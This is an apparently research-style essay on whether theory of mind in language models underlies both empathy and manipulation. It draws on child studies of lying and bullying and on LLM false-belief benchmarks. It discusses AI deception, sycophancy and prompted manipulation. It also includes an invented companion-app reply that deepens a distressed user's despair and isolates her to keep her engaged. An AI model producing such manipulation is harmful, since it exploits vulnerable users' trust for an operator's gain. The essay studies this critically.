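# Theory of mind in language models as a common basis for empathy and manipulation

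## What theory of mind is, and what it would mean for empathy and manipulation to share it

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and feelings to others and to use them to predict, explain or influence what they do. The psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in 1978, in an article on whether chimpanzees have this ability. Developmental psychologists later applied the concept to children, and in recent years researchers have asked whether large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have theory of mind.

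*LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (Street, 2024) lists therapy, friendship, romance and teaching among the existing uses of language models. In all of them, it helps if the model can work out what the user thinks and feels. The same knowledge would also help a model mislead the user or sell them something they don't need. Empathy and manipulation in a language model might therefore rest on a single ability, but that depends on how these systems work, and the claim could be false in more than one way.

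### False beliefs, and beliefs about beliefs

Psychologists usually test for theory of mind with a false-belief task, which asks what someone with a mistaken belief will do or think. The best-known version is the Sally-Anne task, which Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues published in 1985. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. The test question is where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back.

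Sally will look for the marble in the basket, because she did not see it moved to the box. A child who answers "in the box" has reported where the marble is and ignored what Sally believes. The test works because Sally's belief is false. If she had watched the move, a child could answer correctly just by knowing where the marble is, without thinking about Sally.

Sally's belief about the marble is a first-order belief, which is a belief about the world. A second-order belief is a belief about what someone else believes. *Five-Year-Olds' Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* (Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge, 2017) illustrates it with a story about a brother and sister. Murat leaves his chocolate in a drawer and goes out. His sister Ayla moves it to the toy box, and Murat sees her through the window, but she does not notice him. Ayla therefore thinks Murat will look in the drawer,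 although he knows the chocolate is in the toy box. In a variant, their mother later moves the chocolate to the TV stand while both children are out, so each depth of reasoning gives a different answer to where Ayla thinks Murat will look. "TV stand" is the real location, "toy box" is where Murat believes the chocolate is, and "drawer" is where Ayla believes Murat thinks it is. Children start to pass first-order tasks at around four and second-order tasks one to three years later.

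All of this involves only observing from outside. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) adapted the Sally-Anne task by putting the participant inside the scene and setting a goal for what Sally should end up believing. They tested a form of planning theory of mind, the ability to find out another's mental states and choose an action that will change them in an intended way. The participant moves objects and sends characters in and out of simulated rooms, and the same few actions can leave a character with a true or a false belief. Creating a false belief takes more work because the participant must also keep the character from seeing anything that would reveal the truth.

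### Empathy and influence

Perspective-taking is deliberately working out how a situation looks to another person. It is close to what psychologists call cognitive empathy, which is recognising and understanding what another person thinks or feels. Affective empathy is sharing those feelings or being moved by them. *The Dual Facets of Emotion Perception in Adult Attachment Representations* (2026) treats the two kinds of empathy as partly separable and cognitive empathy as closely related to theory of mind. For a language model, "affective empathy" can only refer to questionnaire scores or measured behaviour, such as writing as if a user's grief had moved it.

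Persuasion is the use of communication, fair or unfair, to change what someone believes, wants or chooses. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes fair from unfair persuasion by how the influence works. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons and leaves the person free to weigh them. Manipulation bypasses or exploits the person's judgement, for instance by playing on a known bias or misrepresenting the facts. Either may involve personalisation, which is fitting a message to what the sender knows or infers about the recipient.

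Whether a message bypasses someone's reasoning cannot be the only test of whether it is manipulative. Guilt-tripping someone into a donation bypasses their reasoning, and most people would call it manipulative. But *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that we often accept testimony from a credible source without conscious reasoning too, and nobody thinks a trustworthy witness is manipulating us. This matters when comparing kind messages with exploitative ones, because comfort also works on feelings.

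Deception is causing, or trying to cause, a false belief in someone else to get an outcome other than the truth. The word ordinarily implies intention, and it is unclear whether software has intentions. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) therefore drops that requirement and counts a system as deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth. Sycophancy, a related fault, is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or other people's interests.

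### Language models, and two ways of looking inside them

A language model is a large network of simple computing units that developers train on huge quantities of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how the network turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers that adjust each one based on the surrounding text. For example, the vector for "bat" might start with some features of the animal and some of sport, and lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. The numbers the network computes on the way to its prediction are its activations. Fine-tuning is further training after the main run, which developers use to make the model follow instructions or produce more of the answers that human raters preferred.

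Researchers can record every activation in a model, so they can test what information is present at a given point. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from the activations. If h is the vector of activations at some layer, a linear probe computes a weighted sum, w·h + b. Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that the result is positive when, say, a character's belief is true and negative when it is false. As an example with statements instead of beliefs, Keller and Eisenmann cite a 2024 study in which Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler distinguished true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy, using activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a small open model of that year.

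A successful probe shows that the information is present. It doesn't show that the model does anything with it. For that, researchers use steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction to its activations while it runs: they replace h with h + αv, where v is the direction and α sets how hard to push. If pushing along the "belief" direction changes the model's answers about beliefs, the information probably plays some part in producing them. (The word has a looser use as well. Akbulut and colleagues call it steering when a prompt tells the model to manipulate someone.)

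A language model's user model is what it infers about the person it is talking to and holds during the conversation. It can include the person's beliefs, feelings, and traits such as age.

### A quarrel and two replies

Suppose a user writes that she had a row with her friend Ruth on Saturday and told Ruth that she only calls when she needs something. The user has sent Ruth three messages since and had no answer. She writes that their ten-year friendship is apparently over.

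A reader with a working theory of mind could infer a good deal from this:

- The user believes that the silence means Ruth has ended the friendship. The belief may be false.
- She is afraid of losing Ruth, and probably afraid that her own remark caused it.
- She wants the friendship back, and in the meantime she wants somebody to tell her it isn't over.
- Ruth may believe that the user meant what she said, or that she is still angry.
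- The user may not have considered that Ruth could believe this. If so, she has a wrong second-order belief: she takes Ruth to have made up her mind, while Ruth is waiting to hear that the remark was not serious.

This caring reply draws on the list. "A few days of silence after a fight like that could mean several things, not only that she's finished with you. She may think you meant it. If you didn't, you could send one short message saying so, without asking her for anything, and then give her some time. Is there anyone you could see this evening?"

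A companion app whose owner earns more the longer people stay on it might tell a user whose text has gone unanswered: "Ten years, and she can't answer a text. I think you know what that means. You said it yourself, she calls when she needs something. I wouldn't write again, it will only hurt more. I'm here, though, whatever the hour, and I won't go quiet on you."

Both replies start from the user's belief about the silence. The caring reply makes her less sure of it by offering another reading, while the exploitative one makes her more sure of it, regardless of whether it is true. Both address her fear, but the exploitative reply also gives her something specific to fear. The caring reply describes Ruth's likely state of mind because that is the most useful thing the user could learn, whereas the exploitative reply works only if it leaves this out. A merely sycophantic reply would tell the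 user that she was right to say what she did and that Ruth is oversensitive, which would be pleasant to read but unfair to Ruth.

The example shows that one set of inferences is enough for both empathy and manipulation, but it cannot show that a language model uses such inferences to produce its replies.

### The common-basis claim and its rivals

The common-basis claim is that the same ability to model minds supports both empathy and manipulation in a language model. Street comes close to stating this. She argues that theory of mind supports cognitive empathy in people, so a model that has it may understand users better and answer them more kindly. A model that can adapt an explanation to what a user already knows is also sensitive to what the user could be led to believe, which makes deception possible. She expects many of the risks and benefits to be "intertwined" in advanced systems and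 thinks the danger of manipulation grows as a model's inferences become more accurate.

Nguyen (2025) reaches a similar position in *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, with a focus on safety. He notes that people can use theory of mind to deceive and exploit others, and expects better theory of mind in models to allow more targeted deception, as well as benefits such as better simulations of human behaviour for social science. He also reports that researchers have used probes to find representations of other people's beliefs inside language models, and that steering along the probes' directions changed how well the models answered questions about false beliefs.

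Neither work tests the claim. Street infers what models might do from research on people, and the steering results Nguyen surveys concern belief questions and don't measure kindness or manipulation. Nguyen also recommends looking for methods that reduce the risks of theory of mind while keeping its benefits, such as making a model unlearn something or editing its activations. If the useful and harmful uses both depend on a single ability and nothing else, removing it would remove the benefits too. His proposal could work only if the harmful uses also depend on something the useful ones don't, perhaps a goal or a further skill.

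Some definitions make part of the common-basis claim true without any experiment. If cognitive empathy means understanding what others think and feel, theory of mind supports it more or less by definition. *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (2025) notes that deception in cognitive science involves theory of mind, whereas its own definition requires only that a system's signals induce false beliefs that serve the system's objectives. Under the cognitive-science usage, the deception half of the claim is also true by definition. The claim is worth testing only if it is about results, that is, whether the user gets good support and whether the target is deceived or persuaded.

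One rival view is that neither skill depends on modelling minds. Models learn from text full of condolence letters and sales patter, and they might produce the right genre when prompted without working out anything about the reader. Keller and Eisenmann recount a well-known reason to suspect this. In a standard false-belief story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes it holds chocolate. In 2023 Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the popcorn was visible, and GPT-3.5, which had passed the original test, often still attributed the false belief. Research on persuasion also gives this view some support. Akbulut and colleagues cite large experiments from 2025 in which personalisation made little difference and the amount of factual content mattered much more.

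I don't think either result settles the matter, to put it in the terms a sceptic would accept: both have competing explanations.

 

Pi and colleagues, whose 2025 analysis Keller and Eisenmann also report, found that many of the errors on Ullman's stories came from failing to infer that a person can see inside a transparent bag. When they stated this explicitly, many of the errors went away. Findings on personalisation conflict. Akbulut and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Matz and others in which messages tailored to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive. Personalisation also differs from theory of mind, since a message could use a user's current belief that Ruth has dropped her without using the fact that she is an extravert.

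The other rival view accepts that models represent minds but holds that empathy and manipulation draw on partly separate abilities. Research on people makes this plausible. *Growing decision-making* (2026) cites the view that "theory of mind" and "empathy" are umbrella terms for processes with limited convergence, and *Therapeutic modulation of empathy* (2026) reports that cognitive and affective empathy rely on partly distinct brain networks and that either can be impaired or enhanced without the other. These findings shouldn't be applied directly to language models, which have no such networks. They also separate cognitive from affective empathy, not empathy from manipulation, since a good counsellor and a good swindler both need cognitive empathy.

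A more relevant division might be between recognising feelings, which matters most for comfort, and tracking who knows what, which matters most for deceit. Results from Slater and colleagues hint at this division. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, the odds of successfully planting a false belief were about a sixth of the odds of producing a true one. But the harder task may require more of the same ability rather than a different one.

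### Four predictions

If theory of mind is a common basis for empathy and manipulation, models that are better at one should also be better at the other. Damaging a model's theory of mind should weaken both skills, and improving it should strengthen both. Changing only the model's goal, without changing its understanding of the user, should be enough to switch it from one to the other. Rival accounts predict different results in most of these cases.

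| Test | One common ability | No modelling of minds | Partly separate abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare many models | Both skills rise together | Both may rise together, through general capability | Both may rise, but unevenly |
| Damage theory of mind | Both get worse | Neither changes much | One suffers more than the other |
| Improve theory of mind | Both get better | Neither changes much | One gains more than the other |
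| Change only the goal | The same inferences serve the new goal | The style changes and inferences play no part | The new goal may need skills the model lacks |

Damage to a model's theory of mind has to be selective. A model that can no longer write coherent English will fail at both comfort and fraud, so researchers need to check that unrelated abilities survive. Improving theory of mind may add nothing if the model already reads users well enough for the task, and a null result in that case would be weak evidence against the claim.

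Changing the model's goal is easy, but the results can easily be misread. Akbulut and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, a model from 2025, a covert goal in its instructions and found that it could produce manipulative behaviour when prompted to. That fits the common-basis claim, but it fits the genre explanation equally well, because a prompt can elicit a manipulative style as easily as a manipulative use of inferences. The quarrel example allows a sharper test. A researcher could add to the user's message that Ruth's father went into hospital on Sunday. This is a likelier cause of the silence, so both replies should change. The caring one should mention the hospital, and the exploitative one has to explain it away or steer the user's attention elsewhere. If the goal changes the tone but neither reply responds to the new fact, the model is probably not using a picture of anyone's mind.

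Comparing models is the easiest of the four tests and the weakest, because general capability raises almost every score. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten standard benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. Every benchmark had a loading on that factor (roughly, its correlation with the factor) above 0.76. Two tests that share only such a factor will correlate at the product of their loadings, which is about 0.58 even if both loadings are just 0.76. If tests of empathy and manipulation behave like those benchmarks, a correlation of that size would not be evidence of a special link between them.

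*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.82 across eight benchmarks, but a correlation of only 0.04 between a test of writing code and a test of hard general knowledge. Some of the paper's correlations use data from as few as five models, so a single odd figure may be noise.

Researchers usually control for general capability by subtracting what it explains. Suppose that empathy and manipulation scores each correlate at 0.8 with a general score, and at 0.7 with each other. General capability alone would produce a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 between them. The partial correlation, which measures what remains once the general score is held fixed, is (0.70 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64), or about 0.17. Even this small remainder could come from some other shared cause, such as fine-tuning that made a model more fluent in conversation. Comparing models with equal general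 scores but unequal theory of mind would be more informative, if researchers can find enough such pairs.

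## How mind-reading relates to kindness, lying and exploitation in people

Most of the evidence that empathy and manipulation share a basis comes from research on people, especially children. Children acquire theory of mind over a few years and at different speeds, so psychologists can look at what else changes as it develops. They can also teach it to children who lack it and see how those children use it.

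### Teaching honest children to lie

Children who do better on theory-of-mind tests tend to lie more, but this doesn't show that theory of mind makes lying possible. In South Carolina Public Radio's *Is Your 4-Year-Old A Liar?* (2015), the psychologist Tania Lombrozo points out that theory of mind and lying both emerge spontaneously as children grow up, and that various factors influence them.

Ding, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*, got round this problem by teaching theory of mind to children who did not yet lie. In a hiding game, each child put a candy under one of two cups while the experimenter had her eyes closed. The experimenter then asked where it was and chose whichever cup the child pointed to, so the child could win the candy only by pointing to the wrong one. Each child also had to win ten candies to keep a favourite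 sticker they had picked out. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie*, the researchers selected 42 children of around three who had told the truth in all ten rounds.

The researchers then divided these children at random into two groups and gave each group six training sessions, one every other day. In the theory-of-mind group, an adult showed the child a pencil box, asked what was inside, revealed that it did not contain pencils, and asked what somebody else would think was in it. These children also heard stories full of words for mental states. The control group heard stories without such words and did exercises on physical quantities, so they got similar attention from adults but were taught nothing about beliefs.

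When the children played the hiding game again, those with theory-of-mind training lied in about six rounds out of ten, and the control group lied in fewer than two. The difference lasted for more than a month. However, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, note that both groups lied increasingly often over six days of repeated play, though the trained children still lied more. Apparently, losing the same game every day also teaches children to lie, and the trained children learned sooner. Learning to deceive may also improve theory of mind, as a 2018 study by Ding, Heyman and others found when they taught children to deceive in this game.

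Because the children were randomly assigned to their training, differences in age or upbringing are unlikely to explain the result. But the experiment was small and tested only one very simple kind of lie. The pencil-box exercise also involves an adult repeatedly fooling a child, which might have suggested to the children that tricking people was part of the game. The researchers could not tell which parts of the training produced the effect.

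A later study raises doubts about whether understanding false beliefs leads children to lie. Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, followed 97 Chinese children from just under the age of four and tested them three times, about four months apart. Children who understood that people want different things, and that someone who hasn't seen something doesn't know about it, went on to lie more. So did children who were better at holding back an impulse. Understanding false beliefs did not predict later lying. Children can win the hiding game without that understanding, as long as they realise that the experimenter didn't see the candy and will go wherever they point.

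The children's motive also stayed constant in the hiding game. They all wanted the candy before the training, and the sessions taught them a way to get it without making them want it more.

### Kind lies

Ding and colleagues measured a selfish use of theory of mind, so their experiment supports only the manipulation half of the common-basis claim. Gao and colleagues came close to testing the empathy half with older children. They gave nine- and ten-year-olds a disappointing present and watched whether the children pretended to like it, which is a prosocial lie (one told for another person's benefit). The final sample was 66 children who had not told such a lie at the start.

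The 32 children in the experimental group had one 40-minute session a week for four weeks. They read and discussed stories about misunderstanding, persuasion, double bluff and joking, and answered questions about what the characters thought and what one character thought another was thinking. The researchers left out a story about a white lie because it was too similar to the test. The 34 children in the control group read stories about physical events. Two weeks after the last session, the experimental group had improved more in theory of mind than the control group and were more likely to lie politely about the gift, even after the researchers accounted for memory, self-control, literacy and family background. Six months later the effects had faded.

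The comparison could have been cleaner. Each group had its own student teacher and was taught together as a class, so any difference between the two teachers or classes could look like an effect of the training. The experimental group also wrote their own stories and did vocabulary exercises, which the control group did not. One of the discussion questions was about what a character could do or say to change what another character thinks, which is practice in planning theory of mind and quite close to practising a lie.

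Together with the hiding game, this experiment is still the best human evidence that one ability has both uses. Better theory of mind led some children to cheat an experimenter out of a candy and others to spare someone's feelings. But the two experiments used different children, ages and training, and both measured lies. Neither shows that the same training would make a child better at both comforting and cheating people.

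Tsoi, Hamlin and colleagues (2021) had four-year-olds try to plant a false belief in someone else's mind, either to win stickers for themselves alone or to win them jointly with another player. The children did better when the goal was cooperative. The goal should have made no difference if only the ability to plant a false belief mattered, so how well children use their understanding of other minds seems to depend partly on what they are using it for.

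Telling kind lies seems to depend less on sharing another person's feelings than on being able to represent what that person thinks and feels. Gao and colleagues reach this conclusion, citing one study in which children's prosocial lying was associated with their understanding of emotions but not with their empathy, and another in which training that increased empathy did not lead to more prosocial lies. In *Other-Benefiting Lying Behavior in Preschool Children*, a study of 109 children aged three to five, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that children who understood false beliefs told more lies to win something for someone else.

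### How strong the links are

Experiments like these are rare, and most of the evidence is correlational. *Lying and Theory of Mind* (Lee and Imuta, 2021) combined 81 studies of 7,826 children aged 2 to 14, from 14 cultures, and found a correlation of 0.23 between theory of mind and lying. Another meta-analysis that year, covering 47 papers, found a correlation of 0.17. *Theory of mind and prosocial behavior in childhood* (Imuta, Henry and colleagues, 2016) combined 76 studies of 6,432 children aged 2 to 12 and found a correlation of 0.19 between theory of mind and prosocial behaviour, such as helping, sharing and comforting.

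These correlations are weak. Theory of mind shares about 5% of its variation with lying (the square of the 0.23 correlation) and 4% with prosocial behaviour. If both measures followed a normal distribution, a child in the top half for theory of mind would have a 57% chance of also being in the top half for lying, compared with 50% by chance. For prosocial behaviour, it would be 56%. These figures are too close to suggest that theory of mind is more strongly related to one than the other, especially as they come from different studies with different measures.

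Gao and colleagues report that Lee and Imuta also compared selfish lies with kind ones and found that theory of mind was linked about equally strongly to both. This comparison is fairer than one between lying and helping, because both kinds of lie require the child to mislead someone.

Theory of mind may act as a threshold, which would explain why the correlations are weak even though training more than tripled the rate of lying in Ding's experiment. A three-year-old who doesn't know that the experimenter can be misled won't lie to her, so teaching the idea makes a large difference. Most children past that point can lie if they want to, and how often they do depends more on temperament, upbringing and what they stand to gain. This explanation fits the results, although neither meta-analysis set out to test it.

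Unreliable tests could also contribute, since they lower any correlation. But theory of mind is unlikely to be too hard to change or measure. *Training children's theory of mind* (2016), a meta-analysis of 45 studies with 1,529 children, found that trained children scored well above controls on theory-of-mind outcomes, by about three quarters of a standard deviation.

The averages also combine results that differ a good deal. *Prosocial Behavior in Toddlerhood* reports that Imuta and colleagues found a stronger link with kindness in girls and in children aged six and over, and that only seven of their 76 studies included children under three. *Theory of Mind and Young Children's Behaviour* found the link in girls but not in boys, while an earlier study it cites found the reverse. In an experiment described in *A Mind-Reader Does Not Always Have Deontological Moral Judgments and Prosocial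 Behavior*, a stranger asked young people to help with an extra task and made it clear that they could refuse. Children with better theory of mind helped more, but adolescents with better theory of mind helped less. Perhaps these adolescents were more likely to realise that nobody would mind if they refused.

Theory of mind has no uniform relation to dishonesty either. *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors* reviews experiments that give children a chance to cheat and then ask them about it. In one, preschoolers with higher theory-of-mind scores cheated less. In others, understanding first-order false beliefs predicted whether children lied about having cheated, and understanding second-order beliefs (beliefs about beliefs) predicted whether they could maintain the lie without revealing something only a cheat would know. The same child may therefore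 be more reluctant to cheat and better at covering it up.

### Persuaders and bullies

Persuasion is a useful comparison with lying because it doesn't need a false belief. In *Nimble negotiators* (2018), Candida Peterson, Henry Wellman and Virginia Slaughter gave theory-of-mind tests to 167 children aged 3 to 12 and had them try to persuade someone in unscripted conversations. Some of the children were deaf or autistic, and both groups often develop theory of mind late. Psychologists usually attribute the delay in deaf children with hearing parents to a lack of early conversation, so these children help to separate theory of mind from age. Older children gave richer and more informative arguments, and children who did better on the theory-of-mind tests tended to be more skilled at persuasion.

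Parents and teachers generally want children to develop theory of mind. A child who works out that her father is worried about the cost of a dog, and offers to pay for the food, is using theory of mind to get her way, but she is also addressing his concern. She could use the same ability to exaggerate how lonely she is instead.

In a 1999 paper, *Social Cognition and Bullying*, Jon Sutton, Peter Smith and John Swettenham found that children who led bullying did better on a test of understanding story characters' thoughts and emotions than their followers, their victims and even the children who defended the victims. The study covered 193 children aged seven to ten, whose roles were identified from classmates' nominations. Its results challenged the view, previously held by many psychologists, that bullies understand other people poorly. The researchers argued that a ringleader needs to know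 what will hurt a particular child and how to keep the other children's support.

Nicki Crick and Kenneth Dodge objected that much research on aggressive children has found that they misread other people, for instance by taking an accident for a deliberate insult. They also doubted that a child who pursues harmful goals should count as socially competent. Sutton and his colleagues replied that behaviour can be undesirable without being incompetent. Part of this disagreement is about what "competence" means. If it requires decent aims, no bully can be competent, but competence is then no longer a measure of how well somebody reads minds.

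Later evidence fits less well with the idea that bullies are gifted mind-readers. Shakoor and colleagues (2012) followed more than 2,000 British twins and found that poor theory of mind at age five predicted being a bully, a victim or both at twelve. For children who were bullies but not victims, the association disappeared after the researchers controlled for factors such as IQ and family life. The study grouped hot-tempered and clumsy bullies with those who organise the bullying, so there may still be a smaller group of ringleaders with the profile that Sutton found. The safest reading is that good theory of mind doesn't prevent bullying and may help with some kinds of it.

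### Understanding feelings without sharing them

If two children read others equally well and only one is cruel, something else must differ. In adults, a popular explanation for such a difference is affective empathy. In *Responding to the Emotions of Others* (2005), psychopathy researcher James Blair reviewed the evidence and argued that empathy has separable parts. According to his review, people with psychopathy do reasonably well on tests of working out what others think, but respond less than most people to signs of sadness and fear. Autistic people tend to have more trouble working out mental states, while the evidence that they respond less to others' emotions is much weaker.

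Wai and Tiliopoulos (2012) looked for a similar pattern in the general population by studying the Dark Triad, three traits that psychologists measure in ordinary people as well as in offenders. Machiavellianism is a cynical readiness to manipulate others, narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance, and psychopathy combines callousness with impulsiveness. In 139 people at an Australian university, all three traits were associated with lower affective empathy, but there was little sign of lower cognitive empathy. Wai and Tiliopoulos suggested that people with these traits can read others' emotions and use what they learn, and are less bothered by the harm they do because they don't share those emotions.

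Later studies support the claim that manipulative people share others' feelings less, but they give weaker support to the claim that these people understand others as well as anyone does. In the meta-analysis *Malicious Mind Readers?* (Blötner, Steinmayr and Bergold, 2021), people high in Machiavellianism scored lower on affective empathy, as expected, but also somewhat lower on cognitive empathy. This suggests that manipulative people are on average slightly worse than others at understanding people, and that they differ mainly in how little they share others' feelings.

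Many of these studies also rely on questionnaires that ask people how well they understand others, which narcissists are unlikely to judge accurately. Murphy and Lilienfeld (2019) compared questionnaire scores for cognitive empathy with performance on tests and found that the two shared only about 1% of their variation. A finding that Dark Triad traits leave cognitive empathy intact may therefore mean only that people with these traits think they understand others.

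Not everyone with dark traits has low affective empathy. Heym and colleagues (2021) sorted nearly a thousand people by their questionnaire scores and found a group, which they called "dark empaths", that scored high on both Dark Triad traits and empathy. If the participants' answers are accurate, sharing other people's feelings makes exploitation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Why the pattern may not hold for language models

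Research on people gives decent support to a modest version of the common-basis claim. Theory of mind is useful for kindness, lying and persuasion, and improving it can increase both selfish and considerate lies. A person's theory of mind predicts rather little about how they will use it. That depends on what they want and, on Blair's account, on whether another person's distress deters them.

A language model has neither motives nor character in the usual human sense. The children in the hiding game wanted the candy themselves, whereas a model's aims come from its training and from any instructions an operator or user gives it. A person's character changes slowly, and the Dark Triad traits are supposed to describe someone over years, but the same model can answer a grieving widow in one conversation and write sales scripts in another when only the prompt has changed. Motive is therefore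 even more important as a separate factor in models than in people, which is one reason researchers have tried giving language models Dark Triad traits.

If people hold back from exploiting others partly because suffering upsets them, a system that lacks affective empathy, and so can describe suffering without being upset, resembles the psychopathic profile. But people with that profile also want money, status or excitement, and being able to describe suffering doesn't imply wanting any of these. Training might also give a model a habit of avoiding harm that restrains it as reliably as distress restrains people, though the findings on people don't show how reliable such a habit would be.

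More fundamentally, the childhood evidence is hard to apply to language models because it depends on the order in which children learn things. Ding's three-year-olds did not lie in the hiding game, but after learning about beliefs with a pencil box, they lied about a candy. Nobody had taught them that lie, so we can reasonably infer that they applied a general idea to a new situation. A language model's training text mixes belief tests, kind words and lies together, so we can't make the same inference about the model.

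Weak correlations among children can't settle how closely understanding users is linked to exploiting them in language models. Children vary in theory of mind but have broadly similar brains and grow up among people who correct them when they lie. Models differ in size, training text and fine-tuning, any of which could strengthen or weaken the link.

Researchers can run a much better version of Ding's experiment on language models, because they can train one copy of a model, leave an identical copy alone, and test both copies on comforting and lying. Neither training experiment with children did that.

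## How well language models infer what people believe and intend

Leading language models answer simple written questions about people's beliefs very well. They are less reliable at using those beliefs to predict or judge what people do. Researchers disagree about whether the models' method has much in common with human theory of mind.

### False-belief stories

In early 2023, Stanford psychologist Michal Kosinski gave classic false-belief stories to several language models and argued that theory of mind may have emerged in them as a by-product of learning language. He later gave eleven models a stricter test of 40 tasks. Each task had eight short stories: one in which a character holds a false belief, three closely matched ones in which the belief is true, and reversed versions of all four. A model solved a task only if it got all eight stories right.

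A model that has learned only that people in such stories look in the wrong place will pass the false-belief story but fail the matched stories. Guessing is also unlikely to succeed, since the chance of getting eight two-way guesses right is 1 in 256. The oldest models solved no tasks. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 solved 20%, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-olds solve.

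The strict scoring may exaggerate the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. If errors were independent across a task's eight stories, a model that got 82% of individual stories right would solve about 20% of the tasks, and one that got 96.5% right would solve about 75%.

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) tested eight alterations to Kosinski's original stories, including the transparent bag of popcorn that GPT-3.5 got wrong. In another, a character named Sam cannot read, so the label "chocolate" means nothing to her. GPT-3.5 still assigned a 98% probability to her believing that the bag held chocolate. It assigned 87% to the same answer when Sam had filled the bag with popcorn and written the label herself.

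Only two of the eight alterations involve transparent containers, so a failure to realise that people can see through them can't explain all the errors. In one story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves. Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves too, and then both come back. GPT-3.5 assigned a 99% probability to Mark, who had moved the cat, thinking it was in the basket. Ullman suggests that the model had learned a pattern from many stories like Sally-Anne, in which people look for things where they aren't.

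GPT-3.5 did not fail every time. When the transparent-bag prompt ended by saying that Sam was delighted and loved to eat something, the model preferred "popcorn" to "chocolate" by 58% to 36%. Ullman had first reported this as another failure, but then found that an accidental double space in his original prompt had been enough to change the answer to "chocolate". An extra space doesn't affect what Sam believes, so the episode supports his view that the model's success was fragile. It also shows that a single altered story is weak evidence either way.

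Ullman argues that a few failures like these should outweigh a high average. If a machine answers a hundred small multiplications correctly and then gets 213 × 261 completely wrong, people would suspect that it had memorised the small ones rather than conclude that it had learned to multiply with 99% accuracy.

In 2024, James Strachan, Cristina Becchio and colleagues made a broader comparison, giving five kinds of test to 1,907 people and several models, as IEEE Spectrum reported. GPT-4 matched people on tests of false beliefs. It did better than they did at understanding hints and irony and at explaining "strange stories", in which characters lie, manipulate and misunderstand each other. It did worse only at recognising a faux pas, a remark that hurts somebody without the speaker realising. Llama 2-70B, an open model from Meta, did better than people on faux pas but worse on hints, irony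 and strange stories.

GPT-4's low score and Llama 2's high score on the faux pas test were both misleading. Further tests suggested that GPT-4 could work out the right answer but avoided committing to it, which the researchers attributed to OpenAI's guardrails on opinionated statements. Llama 2 had scored well because it tended to answer no, which was always the correct answer to questions such as "Did Alice know that she was insulting Bob?"

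### Knowing what someone knows, and using it

Both kindness and deceit depend on what people will do as well as on what they believe. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested whether models make that step. In one of their two-sentence stories, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. Each story comes with three questions:

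- Mental state: is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
- Behaviour: will Mary pay for the chips or report the mould?
- Judgement: Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable?

The stories avoid words like "sees" and "thinks", so a model has to work out for itself that nobody can see into a closed can. Gu and colleagues had language models draft 3,600 stories about ten kinds of hidden fact, such as flaws in second-hand goods and the contents of locked phones. They kept the 1,147 stories that all three human checkers approved, and tested 21 models on them. These are the percentages of correct answers for six of the models, where guessing would give 50%:

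| Model | Mental state | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5 | 7.6 | 29.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

A score far below 50% indicates a consistent mistake rather than confusion. When asked whether the character knew the hidden fact, GPT-4o nearly always answered correctly that she didn't, but when asked whether she had acted reasonably, it usually answered as if she had known. Newer models haven't improved steadily. The model with the best behaviour score is o1-preview, a 2024 reasoning model (one that works through a problem in text before it answers). Its successor, o1 (58.8%), and GPT-5, from 2025, both scored lower.

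In one story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox towards the community garden. Asked to think step by step, GPT-4o wrongly predicted that the neighbour would keep a safe distance and call animal control instead of offering to help. Its written reasoning focused on the danger of a snake bite and assumed that the neighbour would know or suspect that the snake was there.

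Telling models to think step by step helped only a little, and a general instruction to consider everyone's mental state helped even less. Showing a model its own answer to the mental-state question worked much better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's behaviour score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% and its judgement score from 24.9% to 84.1%. GPT-4o's behaviour score rose to 82.8%, though its judgement score reached only 42.2%. So at least when predicting behaviour, these models' errors came mostly from not taking the character's ignorance into account, since they could usually reason from it when reminded.

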